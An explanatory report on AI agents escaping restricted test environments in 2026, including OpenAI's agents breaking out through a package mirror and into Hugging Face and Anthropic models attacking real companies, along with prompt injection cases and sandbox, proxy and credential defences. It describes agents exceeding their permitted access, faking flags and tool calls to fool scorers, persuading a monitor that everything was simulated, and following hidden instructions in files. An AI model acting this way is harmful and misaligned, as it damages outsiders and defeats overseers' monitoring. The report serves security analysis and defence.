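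A log records a leak only after the data has gone, and the entry may look harmless. OpenAI says that ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, such as a program starting or a connection attempt, and investigators have to work out why. Codex can therefore also export the user's prompts, the approval decisions and the results of tool calls. These records help, but Anthropic notes that if a hostile web page has led an agent to send data out, the log shows a successful call by an agent that had permission to make it. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect content before the agent acts on it.

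Open access is safest when someone can stop the agent in time. When outside testers need internet access to evaluate an unreleased model, Anthropic now works with them beforehand to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

### Keys that the agent never holds

Besides limiting where data can go, operators can keep passwords and keys outside the sandbox so that there is less to steal. In the first version of Anthropic's hosted agent service, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the service's tokens, which work like temporary passwords. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a hostile instruction could expose the tokens just by persuading Claude to read its own environment. Anyone who obtained them could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

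Anthropic moved the tokens out of Claude's reach. It considered giving each token fewer powers insufficient because that relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and the assumption weakens as models improve. For a code repository, the service uses the token while it sets up the sandbox, and the agent can then fetch and send code without handling the token. Tokens for most other services stay in a vault. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy identifies the session, takes the right credential from the vault and makes the call, so the credential never reaches Claude or the harness.

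Similarly, in Docker's local sandboxes, a proxy on the host adds the key to each outgoing request. The cloud company Vercel uses a firewall to add credentials at the edge of the sandbox, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. A proxy that adds credentials can also restrict which functions of a service the agent may use, and it gives the operator one place to store keys and log their use.

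By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost all of a developer's computer, which Anthropic warns includes credential files. The user has to list the credentials to protect, and Claude Code can then block access to each one or mask it. A command that reads a masked credential gets a placeholder. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value when a request leaves for an approved site, so a stolen placeholder is useless.

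Masking works only if the proxy decrypts traffic, and unless the user specifies which sites may receive the real key, the proxy will supply it to every site on the allowlist. Programs that use Amazon's cloud sign each request with the key they hold, so the proxy has to sign the request again with the real key. It can't do this for some kinds of upload, which then fail.

An agent can still use a key that it can't copy. If the proxy adds a key that permits deleting a database to the agent's requests, the agent can delete the database. Permissions on the service itself therefore still matter, and Anthropic remarks that a company can deploy an agent much more widely if the agent can only read from a database.

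### Data that left through an approved address

In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor disclosed a way for data to leave Claude Cowork even though none of its limits malfunctioned, according to Simon Willison's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026). A file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account.

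Each of Cowork's controls worked as designed. The virtual machine confined Claude to the folder the user had shared, but the stolen files were in that folder. The attack came with its own key, so it did not need the user's credentials, which stayed outside the virtual machine. The proxy checked the upload request's destination against the allowlist and let the request through because the destination was Anthropic's API, which has to be on the list for Cowork to run.

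Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly" but also counts the proxy as the component that failed. Both descriptions make sense, because the proxy correctly applied an inadequate rule. The rule restricted only where requests could go, while the harm depended on whose account received the files. The company's own interface was about as trustworthy a destination as an allowlist could contain, but it would store files for anybody with an account.

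This case led Anthropic to treat approving a domain as granting access to every function reachable there. Before adding a domain, an engineer has to find out what the site lets people do, including people the site's owner doesn't know, and check again when the site adds features.

Removing the address from the list would have broken the product, so Anthropic added a second proxy that intercepts requests to its API and passes only those carrying the token issued to that Cowork session. The proxy rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would let a caller make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere, which could have opened another route out.

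The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers could not have made this check. The servers cannot tell Cowork's requests apart from other customers' requests, and the attacker's key was valid. Only the virtual machine can identify the session's token. But a check there probably depends on the virtual machine's kernel, so it offers less protection once an attacker controls that kernel.

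The fix also covers only one site on the list. To do the same for another site, an operator needs a proxy that can read requests to that site and recognise the right account. This was relatively easy for Anthropic because it issues the tokens and runs the service that receives the requests.

In October 2025, before PromptArmor's disclosure, the security researcher Johann Rehberger revealed the same weakness in the tool that lets Claude run code (Underhill, 2025, *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*). The tool's default setting allowed only package registries and a few other approved domains, including Anthropic's API. Rehberger showed that an attacker could use the API to extract a user's chat histories. The assumption that approved addresses are safe thus failed publicly in two products within about three months.

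### When the user delivers the attack

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, the hostile instruction came from the user rather than from a file. An employee gave Claude Code the attacker's prompt, and Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how often phishing succeeds in general.

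A classifier that compares the agent's actions with the user's request would have found that they matched. Asking the employee for approval might not have helped much either, since the employee already believed the task was legitimate.

Only limits in the environment, which do not depend on anyone's intentions, would have stopped the leak. Either a network rule or a file rule would have been enough here, but having both is safer. Cowork's leak shows that a network rule does not help when the attacker can receive data at an approved address.

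Claude Code's current defaults provide only part of this protection. The sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. The list of approved sites then starts empty, but commands can still read any credential files that nobody has listed for protection. When a command tries to contact a new site, Claude Code normally asks the user, who might say yes in a case like this. A stricter setting makes the proxy refuse without asking.

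After the exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt on the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The staff then added a distinctive string of text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Instructions that arrive through permitted channels

As the Slack thread shows, anything an agent reads can contain instructions, including content the network rules allow. OpenAI gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a problem reported on GitHub. The report, written by a stranger, contains a command that would send part of the project to an outside server. Codex cannot fix the problem without reading the report, so blocking GitHub is not a workable defense.

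Companies often check the tools that connect agents to outside services, but a tool that passes these checks can still deliver unsafe text. Anthropic describes a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a project description with hidden instructions into the model's input. The usual precautions for third-party software, such as pinning the version, verifying the signature and reading the source code, can reveal a malicious program, but they do not examine the text that a harmless program will later fetch.

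Remote tools are harder to check than local ones. A user can inspect a program on their own computer and keep it at a known version, but the operator of a hosted tool can change how it works after the user has approved it. Anthropic keeps reviewing the tools in its own directory. It advises users to treat all others as untrusted and to try them first on fake data, in an environment where they could do little damage.

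Another defence is to screen what a tool returns before the model reads it. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that can do this, and Anthropic says a small, fast model is good enough for the job. Screening adds delay and will miss some attacks. Claude Code also gives the model summaries of search results instead of the raw text. A hostile instruction that gets through may outlast the session if the agent saves it in its memory or in a project file, because the agent will load it the next time it starts.

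Network rules also often cover only some of the ways an agent can reach the network. In Claude Code, the sandbox's list of allowed domains applies to shell commands but not to the built-in tool that fetches web pages, which follows separate permission rules. GitHub's firewall for its Copilot agent covers only programs the agent starts through its command-line tool, and GitHub says users should not consider it a comprehensive security solution. Two agents with identical allowlists may therefore have quite different network access. Anthropic's remedy is to run the whole Claude Code process, including all its tools, inside a container or virtual machine.

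### Indirect paths

Suppose an operator blocks every connection from a sandbox to the internet but lets the agent inside contact an internal service that has internet access. If the agent can get that service to fetch something or send a message, it has an indirect path to the outside. The sandbox's firewall registers only a permitted connection to an internal machine, and the service's outgoing traffic looks like its normal activity.

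Many of the components described above, including package mirrors, web caches, credential proxies and tool servers, are services of this kind. Operators put them between the agent and the internet so that the agent does not need its own connection. Each is safe only as long as it does nothing for the agent beyond its intended job. Under Lampson's rule, an operator has to either confine these services or trust them.

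The operator therefore has to check more than the sandbox's own firewall. They have to list every service the sandbox can reach, then find out what each of those can reach, and so on until they find nothing new. The result can change whenever someone updates a service. Shared storage, such as the skills store that Docker's sandboxes can share, has to be checked in the same way.

After its July 2026 incident, OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access had been insufficient because workloads could reach shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links that might lead outside. Under its new rules, high-risk workloads get neither direct nor indirect internet access, apart from the cached service. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services they can still reach. It is also enforcing network limits around both the sandbox and the whole cluster of machines,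 with further controls intended to stop a compromised workload or service from changing its own limits. The cluster limits matter most for indirect paths, because an agent that takes over a shared service has already got past the sandbox limits.

Anthropic made a comparable change in 2026, when it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The change was part of a security effort that began in early April, and Anthropic says most of that work came before the incidents it disclosed in July. Blocking by default makes mistakes easier to notice, because a missing rule usually breaks someone's work and that person complains, whereas on an open network it leaves a path that may go unnoticed for months. Anthropic also retired some shared internal services and required the rest to verify each other's identity before communicating, which leaves fewer intermediaries that an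 agent could exploit.

These measures protected Anthropic's own clusters, but the incidents it disclosed in July took place in an outside company's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run those tests without internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model's interface, whose keys should stay outside the test environment, and testers should verify this setup before each evaluation. In the Cowork case, data left through the same interface, so even a sandbox with a single permitted connection needs a check on which account its requests use.

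## How did OpenAI's models leave a restricted test environment in 2026?

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's research environment broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they got out through the package mirror, an internal service that supplied software packages so that they would not need direct internet access.

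Most of the public evidence about the environment comes from OpenAI's technical report, but outsiders also examined parts of the episode. Hugging Face investigated the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. JFrog, which makes the mirror's software, reproduced the flaws and fixed them. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices analysing the agents' messages and transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings. The investigation's agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs, so the evidence on those comes mostly from OpenAI.

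### What each part was meant to prevent

Each training or test run got its own container with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. The separate containers were supposed to keep agents away from one another's work. Engineers set the network boundary outside the container, so they could adjust it to the task. Some workloads were supposed to run with no internet or tools, while others got limited browsing or packages. According to OpenAI, the network controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic, block contact with prohibited sites, and let staff see which model had done what on the network.

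The mirror was a copy of JFrog's product Artifactory that OpenAI ran on its own systems. It reduced the containers' direct contact with the outside world and made installation more reliable. Many workloads logged in to it with the same credential. A shared login is easy to manage but probably made it harder to trace an action to a particular agent.

The optional web cache gave some workloads controlled access to web pages. OpenAI says the whole design balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. The design suits a program that might contact the wrong site. It is much weaker against a program that looks for flaws in the mirror itself, and hacking tests measure the ability to find and exploit flaws.

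### From a missing file to a message board

The incident began on May 8, during a training run, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. It had no internet access and could not open them, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent kept looking for another way to reach the documents. It tried to get internet access through the mirror but failed, and happened to leave a file there.

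On May 12, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note in the mirror asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, and the mirror became a message board. The agents did not need to hack anything, because the shared credential let them write to the mirror as well as read from it.

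By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload misused the web cache, which OpenAI provided for reading the web, to make changes on Hugging Face. They found six Hugging Face user tokens already exposed on the public internet and used them to create a repository and set up a small relay program there. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the intrusion that Hugging Face later disclosed. An internal OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised access around that time, but the mirror stayed in use.

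In late June, agents working on a hacking test called ExploitGym took over the mirror. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the test as 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in popular software, including the Linux kernel. The agent must turn a reported vulnerability into a working attack. On June 26, agents found a previously unknown flaw in the mirror that gave them administrator rights over it. They installed their own add-ons and used the mirror heavily for more than a week, until the volume of activity brought it down late on July 4.

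The outage led OpenAI to open a security incident on July 5. Staff found the add-ons and an unauthorised user account, took the mirror offline and had a rebuilt one running early the next day. They removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the types of request agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

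JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praises OpenAI for having a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, and concludes that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. The events of the next few days fit that conclusion poorly. The rebuilt mirror blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses, but agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight UTC on July 8. OpenAI attributes the new breakout to a separate flaw in the mirror that was also unknown until then, so faster patching could not have prevented it because no patch existed.

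### The intrusion into Hugging Face

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets large enough to run for days. On July 8, the agents built a new message board in the rebuilt mirror. Removing the shared credential did not prevent this because the new board required only the permissions needed to install packages. Wijk and colleagues report that the mirror's software does not isolate its users' activity, so agents could notice one another's downloads before any of them tried to communicate. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the main board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

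On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine in which its container ran. A second agent did the same later that day, then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection even after the container had failed, but the agent got around them by exploiting the mirror.

The agents also took over an application outside OpenAI, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal and which anyone could contact without logging in. (Modal says its own platform was not compromised.) They could run programs there with far fewer restrictions than the mirror imposed. OpenAI could presumably still have cut them off, because the agents were running in its containers and sending their instructions from there.

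On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on July 11, the agents got one of Hugging Face's data-processing servers to reveal production credentials, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on a server. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access in several clusters. By July 13 they had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system. On the last day they modified a private source repository and proposed a change to the code, which was closed without being merged.

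Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, when the company still did not know which model had carried out the attack. It had found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, CyberGym. They also read some records of search queries. This fits the view that the agents were trying to do well on a test, but their credentials would have allowed much more access.

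Hugging Face's evidence also supports OpenAI's account of who was responsible. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) recounts that on July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's mirror in its own investigation.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its cyber classifiers switched off. One of the Sol agents reproduced the attack on a different Hugging Face server, so Sol also had the necessary skill.

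The attack had already slowed when Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The researchers could not establish why, but they suspect that an external process ended the runs unexpectedly, in which case the attack may have mostly subsided by accident.

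### Administrator access to OpenAI's cluster

The most serious breach of OpenAI's own systems happened on July 19, six days after the separate attack on Hugging Face ended. Agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape one of the mirror's containers and take over the machine it ran on. In a separate run that day, agents based on another unreleased model found secrets that earlier agents had left in the mirror's storage, where anyone in the environment could read them. They used the secrets to regain administrator rights over the mirror.

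The agents then gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also created load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to other machines, and this may have exposed a small part of the research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

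The leftover secrets show a limit of disposable containers. Destroying a container at the end of a run removes what the agent stored inside it, but not what the agent saved in a shared service. These agents ran on a different model from the one that drove the July attack and could still continue where other agents had stopped.

### Tasks that may have had no solution

ExploitGym uses real vulnerabilities, and it is not always easy to tell whether one can be turned into an attack. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, despite many attempts. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. That estimate need not match OpenAI's 22%, because an agent may get the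 right answer by an unintended route, and a task that no model has solved may still be possible.

Agents had a reason to explore when their task was impossible. Because the tasks involved existing software, agents often thought of downloading another version of the program or looking up instructions online, and both ideas led them to the mirror. The agent that started the main board spent hours on its task before concluding that the vulnerability it had been given could never lead to the flag. It then used the mirror to ask other agents for ideas.

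Long runs also contributed. OpenAI had let some agents reason far more than its products allow, to measure their maximum abilities, and participation in the board rose with reasoning effort. Agents probably also spend longer on hard tasks, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the extra time.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They held back from submitting them because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second check on how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI did not run that check, so the flags would have earned full marks.

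Hugging Face believes that the agents attacked it to steal the solutions, and OpenAI's account is similar. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Their explanation probably deserves more weight than Hugging Face's because they traced messages back to the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face could not see. If they are right, keeping the solutions off the internet would not have been enough to remove the motive.

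Training had made this behaviour more likely. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no function for setting the time. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the timestamp. The model received a reward in cases like this, and such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. That model also trained while the mirror was leaking. A leak in a training environment can therefore do harm later, because the model may learn to look for leaks.

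OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". An agent that could report a task as impossible without failing it would have less reason to look for a way around it. GPT-5.2 often gave up like this in the container escape tests, which lowered its score but also ended its attacks. The research model rarely gave up on any task.

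Better tasks and instructions would make breakouts less likely, but they would not limit what an agent can reach once it starts looking. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the harness and system prompt of its own products cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But with tens of thousands of agents running at once, even rare behaviour is likely to occur somewhere, and a shared message board can then spread one agent's discovery to all the others.

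### One service with three jobs

The mirror was a tool the agents needed, but it was also a channel between runs that were supposed to be separate and a route to the internet. Agents went to the mirror for legitimate reasons and found one another there. They then used what they learned from each other to reach the internet through it, and posted the credentials they found outside for other agents to use.

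The mirror also gave agents a possible way into other sandboxes. On July 9, an agent replaced a trusted test program in the mirror's storage with its own version. Any container that later requested the trusted program could have run the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any container did.

The repairs of July 5 and 6 fixed the known flaw and removed the credential, but the rebuilt mirror was still a shared service with an outside connection. Giving each run its own mirror would have closed the channel between agents, but not the route to the internet. OpenAI could have closed that route by stocking a shared mirror with approved packages and disconnecting it from the internet, though agents could still have communicated through it.

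JFrog similarly observes that agents can use even a leftover upload credential as shared memory. This fits the first message board but doesn't explain the second, which agents built after OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads.

Horatau, a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) that the incident was a classic failure of isolation. The environment was not built to run hostile code, Horatau says, and modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, are designed on the assumption that attackers will eventually break them. This criticism of the design is sound, and OpenAI's own conclusions largely agree with it. But the title goes too far, because a less capable model might well have failed to exploit the poor design. The agents found several flaws in a widely used product that were unknown to its maker, and they adapted within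 days when OpenAI rebuilt the mirror.

The controls also depended too much on each other. Layers of defence are most useful when breaking one does not help with the next. Here, the rule against direct internet access relied on the mirror being secure. An agent that took over the mirror's host could move on to the cluster, and from there it could reach the monitoring tool's credentials and create new network entrances. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* says that containers "don't contain" because of kernel flaws, and that agents are already very good at combining several weaknesses into one path. A security review that rates each weakness separately can easily miss such a path.

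Agents could also alter part of the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Agents had escaped their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands, so that they appeared to run one command while running another. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless OpenAI and the investigators from METR and Redwood Research were looking at different records. All the falsified calls the investigators found were small tests, and the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2017 that an isolated AI might tamper with its monitoring.

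### The repairs

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and initially denied research workloads all outgoing network access. It cut the workloads' access to the mirror and later removed the mirror from that environment. It also deleted the private network links between the containers and the web cache. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack and the models derived from it.

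Removing the mirror was the most direct repair because it eliminated the tool, the channel and the exit. But agents still need packages for many tasks, so any replacement will have to deliver software without letting agents leave anything for one another.

OpenAI also now requires high-risk workloads to run in lightweight virtual machines, which held up better than a full virtual machine in Trail of Bits' August test. This change alone would not have prevented the July attack, because on July 9 the agents already controlled the virtual machine around their containers and got out through the mirror, apparently without having to break out of a hypervisor.

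The two network layers, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster, address that weakness more directly. A cluster-wide limit would have had to let the old mirror contact package registries, but it could have blocked the mirror's other connections. The benefit depends on keeping the exceptions narrow and on managing the two layers separately, because an agent that obtains an administrator account with control over both layers can disable both.

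For that reason, OpenAI is also limiting workloads' ability to change the boundaries that contain them. The July 19 load balancers were an example of such a change, and the next day OpenAI introduced controls to prevent anyone from creating more internet-facing ones. Under the longer-term plan, separate gateways and firewalls will enforce the network rules. The cluster's own administrator accounts must not be able to change these controls, because agents obtained that level of access in July.

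In the new design, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over a machine or even an entire cluster, and aims to leave it "minimal, if any, paths outward" from there. Horatau recommends a similar approach. OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack the environment regularly, because a series of small, seemingly unrelated changes can open an unintended gap. In its August report, OpenAI described much of this work as still in progress.

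The cached web service that high-risk workloads may still use needs careful checking, because in May the agents wrote to Hugging Face through the old web cache. Serving only stored copies would prevent that. If the service also forwards live requests for less restricted workloads, its safety depends on reliably telling the two kinds of workload apart, even when an agent has taken over a machine that belongs to a less restricted workload.

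## What did models do when a test had an open path to the internet?

OpenAI's agents had to break through a package mirror to reach the internet. In two other sets of hacking tests from 2026, the models already had internet access. Anthropic and an outside partner had left a connection open by mistake, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents access on purpose. Models in both sets of tests acted against real people and organisations. Because they didn't have to defeat a sandbox first, the outcome depended on the models' judgement and on the defences of whoever they reached.

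### Four incidents in one partner's environments

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. A seventh run, from January 2026, was discovered in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed while gathering material for METR.

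Irregular, a company that creates hacking tests for Anthropic and helps run them, had built the environments for all seven runs. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise with a single agent that worked for 10 to 34 hours. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access. The prompt did not list the systems that belonged to the exercise or limit where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the network, and neither knew the machines were online.

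In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on the intended target, came across a real company's web application and attacked it. The company was the same each time, and its name was nearly identical to that of the fictional target. Across the four runs, the model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live customer data. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account. It stopped only when the company's server no longer responded.

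Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry where most programmers get Python packages. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

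In the third incident, the environment automatically shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours, partway through the test. The model searched for the target and began attacking nearby machines on the network, which belonged to outsiders. It got into one company's system and downloaded files. Later it recognised that the company was real and stopped.

In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It recognized that the task had become impossible and tried to end the run, but a mistake in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. The model tried to end the run seven more times. Between attempts, it broke into an outside party's machine, gained administrator access, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model's token budget ran out.

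These last two incidents resemble ExploitGym, where OpenAI's agents began exploring after they got stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. To test whether a way to quit would have helped, Anthropic replayed the research model's run with instructions that allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replay began as the model discovered that its target was gone, the model quit within four turns every time. When it began later, while the model was working out whether the internet it had found was real, only 40% of replays ended within ten turns. A way to quit therefore seems to work best before the model has put effort into an alternative.

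In August, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding the known cases is some evidence that the search works, but the reviewer was a Claude model, and Anthropic also found that a Claude model can be persuaded not to raise an alarm. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic hid the written reasoning from the monitor, the figure rose to about 50%.

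### From an operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic blamed the first three incidents more on mistakes in setting up and running the tests than on misalignment in the models. The models had been misinformed and attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped, while Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued after it recognised a real company.

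By September, Anthropic still held that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline, but it now also attributed them to two faults in the models. The first was biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whichever way allowed them to continue, and the second was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even when that could hurt somebody. Anthropic also conceded that in July it had made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

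The new assessment used replays, in which researchers cut off a transcript at some point, changed the evidence shown to the model, and let it continue from that point many times. If a model attacks because it thinks its target is simulated, better evidence that the target is real should make it attack less often.

Signs that its target was real mostly did not change whether Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise. Researchers edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing a package, then replayed it from there. Adding signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the machine on the other end was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package as planned,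 and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that it was acting on real systems. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In one, it noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no operator would read the answer (27% versus 13%).

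Anthropic also examined the model with interpretability tools, which are meant to translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one tool detected a sign that they were real. These tools can produce false output, and Anthropic treats the result as weak support at best. The replays are much better evidence because they compare the same model under different conditions.

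The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring when it is replayed in the same way. Researchers restarted the model from the moment it recognised a real company and let it take up to ten actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic points out that small chances might add up over a long run. For instance, if every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But the reasoning that made it continue once might make it continue every time, so it could have gone on indefinitely. Either way, the stop was probably lucky, and it can't support the suggestion made in July that newer models behave better.

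Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission, because the exercise's network could reach the company and the name matched. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed how often the model engaged with the company's site, which was 69% of replays without the record and 67% with it. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, nearly all of it reading rather than tampering, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. When Anthropic asked the model who had authorised the attack, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

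The January model doesn't fit neatly into either pattern. It never called its surroundings a simulation, but in 87% of its written reasoning it treated the outside machines as connected to the exercise, and it never asked whether it had permission. Anthropic has studied this run less closely than the others and considers it less worrying, mainly because the model kept trying to quit.

The July and September accounts are compatible because they explain different things. The open connection explains how the models could reach outsiders, while biased reasoning and recklessness explain why they attacked after seeing good evidence that they should stop. The September account rules out the more reassuring version of July's, in which well-behaved models were simply fooled. The severity of the misconduct also doesn't match the severity of the damage. Opus 4.7's runs had the most serious effects that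 Anthropic found in July, but the company is most concerned about Mythos 5.

All of this is a developer's assessment of its own models, and other models graded most of the answers. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR had published no report on the incidents by early December 2026, and its other recent work on Anthropic does not provide an independent check on them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had much better access but covers the automation of AI research.

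### Repeating the incidents on purpose

Replays are limited because the model continues a run that has already gone wrong. Anthropic therefore also built new simulated exercises based on its own incidents and on those that others had disclosed. In one, the model gets a capture-the-flag task whose only solution is outside the permitted systems, on a simulated internet. Another AI model simulates the rest of the world and tries to draw out bad behaviour.

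Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. The rate was much lower for both older models (21% for Opus 4.6 and 22% for Opus 4.7) and newer ones (31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1).

These percentages don't show how often a model would attack a real company. The AI model running the exercise was pushing for harmful behaviour, and nobody knows how often real tasks are both impossible and vague about their limits. Whenever a model did severe harm, its written reasoning also showed that it believed, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model believed the machines were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors.

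Anthropic doubts that models can always tell a simulation from the real world, so a model that behaves recklessly only when it believes it is in a simulation may not be safe. Most training takes place in simulations, so a model that guesses "simulation" when it is unsure will usually be right during training, and it may keep guessing that way in the real world. In about 0.025% of attempts during Mythos 5's training, Anthropic found reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused on the grounds that the website was fake.

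In a second exercise, models got ordinary programming and data tasks, rather than hacking tasks, that they could complete only by probing or crossing the edge of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, but its own chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the behavior did not start with Mythos 5.

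The third exercise was a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, with a message board left by other agents and a package manager that led to the internet. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack. But a version of Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs after researchers deliberately trained it in flawed environments that rewarded cheating. This agrees with OpenAI's experience, where one of the models behind the real attack had been rewarded in training for getting around its limits.

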